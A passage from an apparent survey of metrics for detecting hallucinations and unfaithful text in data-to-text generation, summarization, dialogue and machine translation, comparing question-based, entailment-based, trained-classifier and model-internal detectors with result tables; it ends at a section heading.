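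Rebuffel and colleagues created their own training data by using a question-generation model, trained on ordinary text, to produce questions and answers from the reference descriptions in a data-to-text dataset. They then replaced each description with its table and trained new models on the result. To compare answers, they used BERTScore, which measures the similarity of words in context, because a table may contain "France" where a text has "French".

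In one WebNLG input, James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. The metric generates the question "Who discovered 101 helena?" from a correct output, finds the answer, Watson, in the data and gives a score of 1. A worse system generated text in which "james craero watson" is the "discoverts of james patson" and died in California. The metric generates a question about where James Patson died, finds no answer and gives a score of 0.

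The low score is correct because the data do not mention California, but the question is about Patson, who does not exist. The output gives California as Watson's place of death. Even if the data had listed the same place, the question would have had no answer, and a true detail would have scored 0.

These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings of meaning:

| Metric | WebNLG | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
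| BLEU | 0.514 | 0.081 |
| PARENT | 0.640 | 0.095 |
| QuestEval, comparing with the reference | 0.710 | 0.152 |
| Data-QuestEval | 0.735 | 0.182 |

Data-QuestEval did best on both datasets, but its correlation of 0.182 on WikiBio means it explains only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The way it creates training questions may partly explain this. If a drummer's biography names a band that the table omits, the method produces a question about the band and pairs it with a table that has no answer. A model trained on such pairs may learn to guess. WikiBio's tables are also about ten times larger than WebNLG's inputs.

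Even with questions in both directions, a metric can miss omissions. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) found that a question-based metric often missed relevant statements, possibly because a set of factual questions cannot fully cover complex information.

### XQDT: a labelled list of errors

In August 2026 Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, replaced the chain of question and answer models with one fine-tuned language model. It reads the data and the text together and labels each fact as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra. The score follows from the counts:

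$$P = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{extra}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{omitted}}$$

In their example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw and leaves out the year of her death. It also adds her move to Paris and her husband's name. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.55. The labels show which facts lowered the score and separate the true but unsupported additions from the false birthplace.

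The training examples come from matching pairs of data and text in WebNLG and E2E. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues introduced errors mostly by changing the data rather than the text. Removing a fact from the data leaves an extra fact in the text, adding one creates an omission, and altering one makes the text incorrect. When they checked 180 examples by hand, 94% had a valid error with the right label, but 14% also contained an unlabelled error.

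They compared the metrics with human judgments on several datasets. The first two columns give Spearman correlations between each metric's F1 and human scores, and the last two give F1 for detecting E2E texts with omissions or additions.

| Metric | WebNLG texts with precision and recall ratings | WebNLG 2020, single texts | E2E omissions | E2E additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-QuestEval | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
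| Entailment | 0.733 | 0.632 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 0.785 | 0.624 | – | – |
| XQDT (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 0.896 | 0.632 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

XQDT has a large lead only in the first column. That lead also depends on the choice of model, since the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reached only 0.695 on the same ratings. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn the quirks of the artificial errors.

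Additions are the hardest errors for XQDT to detect. It can copy an omitted or incorrect fact from the data, but it has to find an added fact in the text and express it as a triple. Annotators also agreed on E2E additions barely more often than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.104), so no metric could have matched their labels closely.

The study also casts doubt on Data-QuestEval's advantage over PARENT. On single texts from the 2017 WebNLG challenge, PARENT had a slightly higher Pearson correlation with ratings of meaning (0.792, against 0.781 for Data-QuestEval). Data-QuestEval was better at ranking the nine systems (0.949, against 0.882 for PARENT).

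A list of errors can also guide corrections. When another model used XQDT's labels to revise triples extracted from text, F1 rose by up to 9.9 points. Revising generated descriptions helped much less. For one Llama model, BLEU rose from 53.81 to 53.93, though the original descriptions were already good.

### Checking statements with database queries

XQDT needs structured data to compare with the text. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) creates that data from ordinary documents. Its method, TeQHallu, has a language model build a database from the source and write queries in SQL, a standard database language, to check the output. The model then compares the query results with its own initial judgment and gives a verdict.

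In one example, the source lists foods that contain gluten, and the answer adds two that aren't in the source, whole wheat flour and barley sugar. Checking with a single prompt flagged only an unsupported health note at the end of the answer. The database query returned every food listed as containing gluten, and the results did not include the two added items.

Vukovic and colleagues tested the method on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of business data with hallucinations marked by people. All the results below use Gemini 2.5 Flash and are averages over the three tasks:

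| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 48.2% | 95.4% | 61.6% |
| Checking claims one by one | 53.3% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
| Looking up attribute–value pairs | 52.1% | 94.8% | 64.9% |
| TeQHallu | 61.7% | 88.9% | 71.3% |
| Strict matching of database entries | 39.9% | 51.3% | 39.7% |

The database mainly reduces false alarms. It helps only when the language model uses it as evidence, since strict matching did worse than a direct prompt (last row). In Vukovic and colleagues' results, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the task scored slightly higher than TeQHallu, at 71.8%, although they write that TeQHallu outperforms it. Two other fine-tuned detectors reached 72.8% and 78.0%. Unlike these detectors, TeQHallu needs no labelled training data, but it uses five prompts instead of one. The gain also depends on the model, since F1 rose by 2.3 points with Qwen3 but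 did not rise with GPT-OSS.

As with the basketball extractor, a missing record can cause a wrong verdict. Vukovic and colleagues checked 150 databases by hand and found that 22 had lost information from the source. The final verdict was wrong for 8 of those 22 and for 8 of the 128 complete databases. Half of the 16 errors therefore occurred with an incomplete database, although Vukovic and colleagues conclude that most errors come from the model's reasoning.

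The method has another weakness in dialogue. Vukovic and colleagues built each database from the conversation they were checking, so a system's false statement about a hotel could enter the database and then appear to be supported by it. On 210 task-oriented conversations, the method raised Gemini's F1 from 53.5% to 58.1% but lowered its recall from 97.3% to 57.3%.

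## Entailment metrics and trained consistency classifiers

The metrics in the previous section turn a text into records or questions before checking it, and each step can introduce mistakes. An entailment metric skips those steps and tests directly whether the source makes the text true. It uses *natural language inference* (NLI), a task in which a model receives two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The model outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). These three probabilities add up to 1.

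Suppose the premise is "Houston beat Denver 108–96 and now has 18 wins and 5 losses":

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Houston won the game | Entailment | Faithful |
| Houston's record is 18–4 | Contradiction | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Houston has won six of its last seven games | Neutral | Extrinsic hallucination |

Neutral is one of the three labels in NLI, but it counts as an error when the premise is a source and the hypothesis is generated text, because the source doesn't support the text. A metric that flagged only contradictions would accept any invented detail that the source doesn't rule out. Most entailment metrics therefore use the probability of entailment as the score, and *TRUE* labels both neutral and contradicted texts as inconsistent.

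The rule is too strict for harmless personal remarks in conversation, which no source could entail.

### Checking data and text in both directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, applied NLI to structured data. An NLI model needs sentences, so they convert each triple with a template such as "X is located in the Y". Where a relation has no template of its own, they use a general one, "The [relation] of X is Y". They then run RoBERTa, a language model already trained for NLI on general English, in both directions:

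1. To find omissions, they use the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. If the text doesn't entail a fact, it has left that fact out.
2. To find additions, they join all the facts into one premise and use the whole text as the hypothesis. If the facts don't entail the text, it contains something extra or wrong.

A check succeeds if entailment is the most probable of the three labels. In one example, the data contain the facts that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The system generates the sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

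| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Present |
| Both facts | The text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | Addition |

The metric correctly finds one omission and one addition. The model labels both as contradictions, but neutral would be the better label because a pub may well admit children. This mistake doesn't affect the result here because the metric counts both contradiction and neutral as failures. It would matter if someone used the same model to separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations.

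For restaurant descriptions from E2E, Dušek and Kasner had expert labels, and compared their metric with the pattern-matching script that Dušek and colleagues had written for that dataset. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Texts | With errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Script's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 system outputs | 38 | 36 | 7 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
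| 200 texts by crowd workers | 80 | 50 | 30 | 70.0% | 88.5% |

The script is more accurate, but it relies on handwritten patterns that work only for restaurants. The entailment metric needed only eight short templates, and it can detect additions that no pattern covers, such as a claim that a restaurant is "beautiful". It is weaker when writers and readers share a convention. For example, E2E texts often express "not family-friendly" as "adult only", which the metric flags because one doesn't strictly follow from the other.

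On 2,230 WebNLG outputs, the metric agreed with crowd workers' ratings more than 75% of the time and caught 77.2% of the texts they had rated as faulty. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 disagreements and sided with the metric in 42 and with the workers in 51. Workers tended to mark down clumsy but accurate texts. Correcting for the workers' errors would put the metric's accuracy at around 85%, assuming it was right wherever it agreed with them. Some of the metric's errors came from poor templates. For example, "X was Y" works for a nationality recorded as "French" but not for one recorded as "United States".

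Testing entailment in both directions makes sense only if the text should include every fact. A basketball report selects from hundreds of statistics, so the omission test would flag nearly all of them, and only the test for additions is useful.

### Long sources and SummaC

NLI training sets mostly pair one sentence with another, and models trained on them can fail when the premise is a whole article. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. Given both texts whole, an NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Their remedy is to split both texts and compare every pair of sentences:

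| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, the simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value for each of the $N$ summary sentences and averages them:

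$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

Here the score is 0.67, and without the unsupported sentence it would be 0.985.

Averaging hides a single error in a long text: if nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the result is still 0.89. *TRUE* suggests taking the minimum instead, which would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. Taking the maximum over an article's sentences is less reliable for long articles, because each extra sentence is another chance for a spurious match. If an irrelevant sentence had a 1% chance of a high score, an article with 50 of them would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one high score. A second version of SummaC therefore sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into a histogram and learns to convert the histogram into one score.

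Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of news summaries. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of faithful texts a metric accepts and the share of unfaithful texts it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The simple version scored 72.1% and the learned one 74.4%. The question-based QuestEval scored 69.4% and was about 19 times slower.

How much splitting helps depends on the NLI model. With a model trained only on MNLI, a general NLI collection, the simple version scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on VitaminC, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, it scored 72.1% on both. The better training data thus raised the whole-text score about as much as splitting did. Splitting can also miss real support, since a summary sentence may combine facts from two article sentences, neither of which entails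 it alone.

### How the families compared in TRUE

*TRUE* put these metrics in one test with question-based and similarity-based ones. Its entailment model is T5, with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI, a collection of examples chosen because they had fooled earlier NLI models. These are average areas under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100, over nine datasets:

| Metric | How it works | Average |
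|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on ANLI | Entailment, whole texts | 81.5 |
| SummaC, simple version | Entailment, sentence pairs | 81.4 |
| Q² | Questions and answers | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | Probability of the text under a language model | 72.2 |
| QuestEval | Questions and answers | 71.4 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words in context | 71.4 |
| FactCC | Classifier trained on artificial errors | 66.7 |
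| Word-level F1 | Word overlap | 63.8 |
| Average of the top three | Combination | 86.0 |

Entailment and Q², the better question-based metric, led the rest by more than eight points. Part of that lead comes from model size, because the top entailment model and Q² both ran on the 11-billion-parameter T5. A smaller T5 trained on ANLI averaged 76.8, only 4.6 points ahead of BARTScore. But size doesn't explain the whole lead, because SummaC did as well as the large T5 with a far smaller network.

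No metric scored best on every dataset. Q² was clearly better on two of the three dialogue datasets, though Q²'s creators had labelled one of those two. On the third, BEGIN, plain word overlap scored 86.4, higher than any of the top three metrics, because the faithful replies in BEGIN share many more words with their passages than the unfaithful ones do. Averaging the top three metrics helped because they tend to fail on different examples. In 85% of the cases where the average was right and at least one of the three was wrong, only one was wrong.

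All three metrics got worse once the source exceeded about 200 words, even SummaC, which splits the text. They also missed small errors in otherwise accurate texts. For example, all three accepted a reply that called "philately" a French word, when the passage describes it as the English version of a French word.

### Training on artificial and real errors

NLI training sets contain few of the kinds of errors that text generators make, so researchers have also trained classifiers to detect unfaithful text. Training them requires many unfaithful examples, and the easiest way to get these is to introduce errors into faithful text.

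FactCC's training examples were made with rules, such as negating a sentence. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the classifier reached 75.9% on FactCC's own human-labelled summaries but only 57.6% and 59.4% on two other collections. A later training set, DocNLI, also relied on replacing words and names, according to *TrueTeacher* (2023). A classifier can learn to spot such replacements without learning to recognize a fluent sentence that adds information missing from its source.

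For FaithDial, the corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia, Dziri and colleagues had real errors to learn from. They trained a classifier, which they call a critic, on 14,000 replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful ones, including the workers' rewrites. They compared it with the same network, RoBERTa, trained on other data:

| Training data | Accuracy on FaithDial's test replies | Accuracy on BEGIN |
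|---|---|---|
| FaithDial replies | 86.5% | 71.6% |
| MNLI (general NLI) | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| DNLI (dialogue) | 30.9% | 59.8% |
| DECODE (dialogue) | 38.5% | 58.8% |

The two dialogue collections train a model to find contradictions within a conversation. They probably transferred badly because an unsupported remark seldom contradicts the passage. Training on real errors helped, but the critic may also have learned to detect differences in style, since many of its faithful examples came from workers following FaithDial's rules, while the hallucinated ones were unedited chat. That might be one reason it missed most hallucinations in replies written by models.

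AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, is instead trained on existing data. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) report in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that it uses 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and summarization. The metric splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each output sentence against every chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores, as SummaC does. The larger chunks are more likely to contain all the sentences a fact depends on. On all 11 *TRUE* datasets, AlignScore averaged 86.2, compared with 82.5 for SummaC. Without the fact-checking and paraphrase datasets, which are kinds of data AlignScore had trained on, the averages on the remaining eight were 82.0 and 78.7.

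Wang and colleagues also found that AlignScore gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Removing the comma from "2,000 ft" lowered a correct sentence's score from 0.98 to 0.02. Some of AlignScore's training labels were also wrong. To create false answers for question-answering data, its creators removed the right answer and had a model fill in the blank, but the model often filled in the right answer again.

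Wang and colleagues cleaned the training data and used about a tenth of it. With the same kind of network, this raised the average over their benchmarks from 83.2 to 84.1, so most of the 4.7 million examples were unnecessary. Switching to a network already trained for NLI raised the average to 86.0, which was more than half of the total improvement, and adding examples with altered names and numbers raised it to 86.4.

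### MiniCheck's missing sentences

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, create unsupported claims by changing the source rather than the claim. They split a claim into facts and have GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then writes one document that contains all the sentences and another that omits one of them. Suppose the claim is that Ada Cole's band won a prize in 1975. The full document says that Cole played in Redwing and that Redwing won a prize in 1975. Without the first sentence, the document still mentions a band, a prize and the right year, but no longer supports the claim.

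The claim is the same in both cases, so a classifier can't rely on odd wording. It has to check every fact and combine information from different sentences. A second method removes sentences from documents written by people, so the training texts aren't too artificial.

Training data had a large effect on accuracy. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that then combined ten human-labelled datasets, Flan-T5 trained on 163,000 ANLI examples scored 61.4% in balanced accuracy. MiniCheck, the same network trained on 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from ANLI, scored 74.7%. AlignScore scored 70.4%, and GPT-4, prompted to do the same task, scored 75.3%. Running the benchmark cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck.

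However, removing sentences does not teach a model to calculate. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) rewrote school mathematics problems as documents with right and wrong claims about the result. A larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, classified 51.3% of the claims correctly, while guessing would give 50%. Tang and colleagues also trained MiniCheck only on English and did not systematically test it on other languages. MiniCheck gives one verdict for a whole claim, without showing which part is wrong.

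### Marking individual words

Token-level detectors address that last problem by labelling each word or part of a word as supported or unsupported. One of them, LettuceDetect, builds on the hand-marked hallucinations in RAGTruth. Qi and colleagues note that RAGTruth also separates evident hallucinations from subtle ones.

Few languages have such data, so Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, used LettuceDetect's tools to produce artificial errors. They started from questions with correct answers taken from Wikipedia articles. GPT-5-mini changed a fact, date or number in each answer, usually slightly, and listed the characters it had changed. They labeled every token that overlapped a change "unsupported". A detector with 140 million parameters found unsupported tokens with an F1 of 0.87 in Danish and 0.86 in German. The best large model in *From Twisted Facts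 to Rogue Agents* (2026) located hallucinated passages in English with an F1 of 0.73, on a different test.

The detector got those Danish and German scores on the same kind of artificial errors it was trained on. The correct answers also appear word for word in the articles, so the detector could score well by flagging any word that is missing from the article. That shortcut would fail on paraphrases and in languages such as Icelandic, where nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence. Thoresen and Smart's detectors flagged at least one token in 60% of the Icelandic answers by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, and in 7% of its English answers. The model may well be worse in Icelandic, but Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates for languages with less data.

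### Small checkers in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* now covers 11 datasets, in which each example consists of a document, a claim and a yes-or-no label. These are results for some of the best checkers small enough for a company to run itself:

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
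| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 1 billion | 79.2% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |

The figures for nimble, Decider and Clef come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which took them from the leaderboard in November. Companies released these three in 2026 as "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text.

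ThinknCheck writes a short rationale before its verdict. Its score is high for its size, but Rao and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own development examples, which come from the same 11 sources and follow the same labelling conventions. They report that the score drops to 57.5% without the rationale. This drop probably exaggerates the value of reasoning, because MiniCheck versions with about a third as many parameters reached almost 73% on the ten-dataset benchmark without reasoning.

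On SciFact, a separate set of scientific claims, ThinknCheck scored 64.7%. MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, the same as a checker that always gives the same answer. But the version of ThinknCheck without rationales scored 21.7%, far below guessing, which suggests a problem with that test or its scoring.

The ranking of the leading checkers means little. Hobbs and Hinson put the margin of error at about one point either way for the system they sell, which combines three models and scored 79.5%. Faulty labels also limit what any checker can score. A review of LLM-AggreFact and another benchmark, HoVer, found 9.1% of examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled, according to *FaithLens* (2025), which presents an 8-billion-parameter detector that explains its verdicts. Progress also varies by dataset. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, MiniCheck scored 59.0% in 2024 and nimble-v4-max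 scored 60.4% in 2026.

Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of error a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson tested two unnamed commercial decision models on all 29,320 claims. Both accepted almost 90% of the supported claims but caught only about 66% of the unsupported ones. The models did worst on multi-sentence news summaries, where often a single detail was wrong. Of 57 unsupported summaries, one model caught 21 and the other 19.

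## Metrics that use the model's own uncertainty and internal signals

Entailment models and the other metrics so far evaluate finished text without using the internal signals of the model that wrote it. These signals are the probability the model gave each word and how strongly each part of the input affected that choice. They can expose a hallucination because a model that lacks the information for a word tends to spread its probability over many candidates, and a model that ignores its source chooses the next word based on its own earlier words. Detectors that use only these signals are *internal*, and those that use a second model are *external*.

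### Predictions with and without the source

If a table supports a word, a model should predict the word more easily with the table than without it. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) uses this idea to find unsupported words in WikiBio's reference biographies. The method trains two networks of the same design, one to write biographies from tables and the other on the biographies alone.

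Suppose Ada Cole's table gives her occupation but not her nationality, and the reference says "Ada Cole was a French drummer". After "Ada Cole was a", the two networks might give these probabilities:

| Next word | With the table | Without the table |
|---|---|---|
| drummer | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The network with the table expects "drummer" and gives "French" a lower probability than the network without it, so "French" is suspect. The score for a reference $y$ with table $x$ is the share of its words for which both things happen:

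$$\text{hal}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_t \ne y_t \ \text{and}\ p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) > p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big]$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the word to which the network with the table assigns the highest probability. If only "French" fails the test, the score is 1/6.

Filippova then sorted the training examples into five groups by score, added a tag for the group to each table, and trained a new model on the tagged data. When the model wrote biographies with the tag for the cleanest group, raters judged 66% of them faithful, compared with 51% for a model trained without tags. The biographies still expressed an average of 4.5 table cells. PARENT's F-score fell slightly, from 51.8 to 50.9, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the improvement.

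A simpler score, the share of a reference's words that are missing from the table, raised the share of faithful biographies further, to 76%, but the biographies covered only 4.3 table cells on average. This score also penalizes reasonable inferences. It was high for a reference that calls a man a footballer and manager, although the table implies both by listing his clubs and his years as a manager. The score based on two networks was zero for the same reference.

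Comparing two networks probably misses added details that the table suggests but does not support. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Frank Lino, a member of a crime family whose table includes the caption "FBI surveillance photo". A standard model called him a criminal defense attorney. The mention of the FBI may well make "criminal" easier to predict, and if so, the comparison would not flag the word.

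Tian and colleagues measure instead how much each word drew on the table. Their networks use *attention*, a mechanism that weights the parts of the input as the network produces each word. The confidence score for word $t$ is

$$C_t = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $A_t$, between 0 and 1, is the influence of attention to the table, and $P_B$ is the probability from a language model that does not see the table. A name copied from the table scores well because $A_t$ is high. A word like "is" scores well because any biography might contain it. With $A_t = 0.3$ for both, "is" with $P_B = 0.9$ gets 0.93, while "attorney" with $P_B = 0.05$ gets 0.34.

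A model trained to keep this score high cut Lino's biography off at "is an American". In Filippova's evaluation, raters found 92% of this model's sentences at least mostly faithful, compared with 80% for the model that used tags from the two-network score. However, the first model's sentences covered an average of only 4.1 table cells.

### Sequence log-probability

The cheapest internal signal needs no second network. *Sequence log-probability* is the average logarithm of the probabilities that a model gave to the $L$ words it wrote:

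$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_L}{L}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the first word given the source, and each later $p$ also depends on the words already written. A four-word translation with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 scores −0.20, and one with 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 scores −1.00. Dividing by the length keeps long translations from scoring worse just because they have more words. The model calculates these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

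Guerreiro and colleagues compared log-probability with nine other detectors in their 2022 study of German-English translation. They trained a standard Transformer on two-thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. They then selected the translations that each detector scored worst and a sample of its other low-scoring ones. Professional translators labelled 2,048 of the 3,415 selected translations as correct, 1,073 as having ordinary errors and 294 as hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

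These are the results for eight of the detectors:

| Detector | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | Low quality, given the source and a reference | Found the most hallucinations |
| Log-probability | Low average word probability | On a par with COMET |
| Ignored words | Source words that received little attention | Second best without a reference |
| Disagreement | Differences between ten retranslations with random parts of the network switched off | Found a good share |
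| COMET-QE | Low quality, given only the source | Missed nearly all fully detached cases |
| Repetition | A four-word phrase that recurs much more than any in the source | Found 32 of 86 oscillatory cases, with no false alarms |
| Repeated output | One translation for several different sources | 10 of the 47 translations it flagged were hallucinations |
| Attention to the end marker | Attention concentrated on the symbol that ends the source | Nearly everything it flagged was correct |

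COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translation quality. COMET-QE does the same without a reference translation, so it can be used on new text. The two perform about equally well in ordinary evaluations, so COMET-QE's failure on the most extreme errors was surprising. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too few very bad translations. A developer who accepted the translations flagged by log-probability as hallucinations only when COMET-QE agreed would lose nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had found.

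The disagreement detector works because most hallucinations are unstable. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations flagged using log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each, and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. COMET-QE was useful for choosing a good translation from the ten, even though it could not distinguish hallucinations from less severe errors.

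The corpus cannot show how many hallucinations all ten detectors missed, because its translations were selected using those detectors. It also covers only one model and one language pair, and the 118 fully detached hallucinations include only 44 different sentences.

### Source contribution, attention and sentence similarity

A hallucinated translation should draw little on the source text, and a method called ALTI+ measures how much it does. ALTI+ treats the output of each network layer as a sum of contributions from individual words, follows these contributions through the layers, and calculates what percentage of the influence on each translated word came from the source rather than from the words already translated.

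Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on the same German-English corpus. For all hallucinations, its area under the ROC curve was 84.9, little better than log-probability's 83.0. It did much better than log-probability on fully detached hallucinations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of these, 67.4% of ALTI+'s detections were correct, compared with 31.0% for log-probability. Partial hallucinations may be harder to detect because the method averages the source text's contribution over the whole translation.

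An external method based on LaBSE did better still, with an area under the curve of 91.7. LaBSE converts sentences in different languages into vectors and was trained to pick the true translation of a sentence from a set that included wrong ones. The detector compares the vectors of the source and the translation and flags pairs whose vectors point in different directions. However, when it caught 90% of hallucinations, only 25.9% of the translations it flagged were hallucinations. A multilingual entailment model that checked whether the source and translation entailed each other reached 90.9, although it was not designed to assess translations.

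Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, returned to attention. Optimal transport measures how different two distributions are by the cost of turning one into the other. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of attention that source word $i$ receives, averaged over the translation. The first version of the detector compares these shares with an even spread over all $n$ words:

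$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\pi_i - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

For a four-word source, attention shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 are a distance of 0.10 from an even split. If the final full stop gets 0.90 and the others get 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the distance is 0.65. A second version compares the shares with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances. The final detector uses the first version for extreme cases and the second for everything else.

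The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each type of hallucination. CometKiwi is a newer quality estimator than COMET-QE, and its training data included some hallucinations.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Optimal transport | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| CometKiwi | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
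| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Log-probability is weakest at detecting repeated phrases, probably because each repetition makes a phrase easier to predict and so raises the average probability.

### HalOmi's 18 translation directions

All these comparisons used translations by one German-English model. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test built with NLLB-200, a multilingual model. It covers translation in both directions between English and eight other languages (five high-resource languages plus Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and between Spanish and Yoruba. Professional translators marked hallucinated and omitted words and graded each translation by how much of it was affected. The dataset contains 2,865 translations, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), which uses it to test a detector based on word alignment.

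A detector's score on HalOmi is the percentage of pairs of translations with different grades that it ranks in the right order, so random guessing scores 50. This scale is similar but not identical to the area under the ROC curve, so the order within each column is more informative than the difference between columns.

| Detector | German-English corpus | HalOmi, average |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 78 |
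| Multilingual entailment | 90.9 | 67 |
| Optimal transport | 87.2 | 53 |
| ALTI+ | 84.9 | 74 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 79 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 75 |

Several methods that had outperformed log-probability now did worse than it, and optimal transport dropped almost to chance. Dale and colleagues had largely reproduced its original results on the German-English data, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the drop. About 75% of NLLB's attention goes to the symbol that ends the source sentence, which could hide other differences, but removing that symbol from the calculation barely helped.

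External detectors' scores fell most in low-resource languages, probably because the models behind them had seen little text in those languages. When the task was to detect hallucinations and omissions together, LaBSE's score fell from 83 in high-resource directions to 67 in low-resource ones, and the entailment model's fell from 79 to 52. Log-probability's score barely changed, from 69 to 67. BLASER-QE, a quality estimator built on sentence vectors for many languages, scored highest in both groups, at 85 and 79.

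Log-probability is nearly useless for detecting omissions, scoring 56 when tested on them alone, because a model can assign high probability to every word it writes and still leave out half the sentence. The best method, which scored 77, reverses ALTI+ to measure how much each source word contributed to the translation.

To find individual hallucinated words, Dale and colleagues subtracted each word's log-probability given an empty source from its log-probability given the actual source. In high-resource languages, this worked better than log-probability alone. Filippova made much the same comparison, but used two networks instead of one.

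Some errors remain because a correct translation can also have a low probability. NLLB correctly copied the single word "Kemet", an ancient name for Egypt, into Spanish, but gave it a log-probability of −2.76, lower than the −2.40 of a fully hallucinated translation. The word is rare, and such short texts were uncommon in NLLB's training data. Some of the hallucinations counted as missed are debatable, such as a translation that expands "the House" to the Spanish for "House of Representatives".

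Dale and colleagues also had the annotators label translations from a copy of NLLB whose connection to the source they had deliberately weakened. ALTI+ scored higher than log-probability on these translations (83 to 72) but lower on natural ones (74 to 79). A detector that does well on induced hallucinations may therefore do worse on natural ones.

### Unfamiliar subjects

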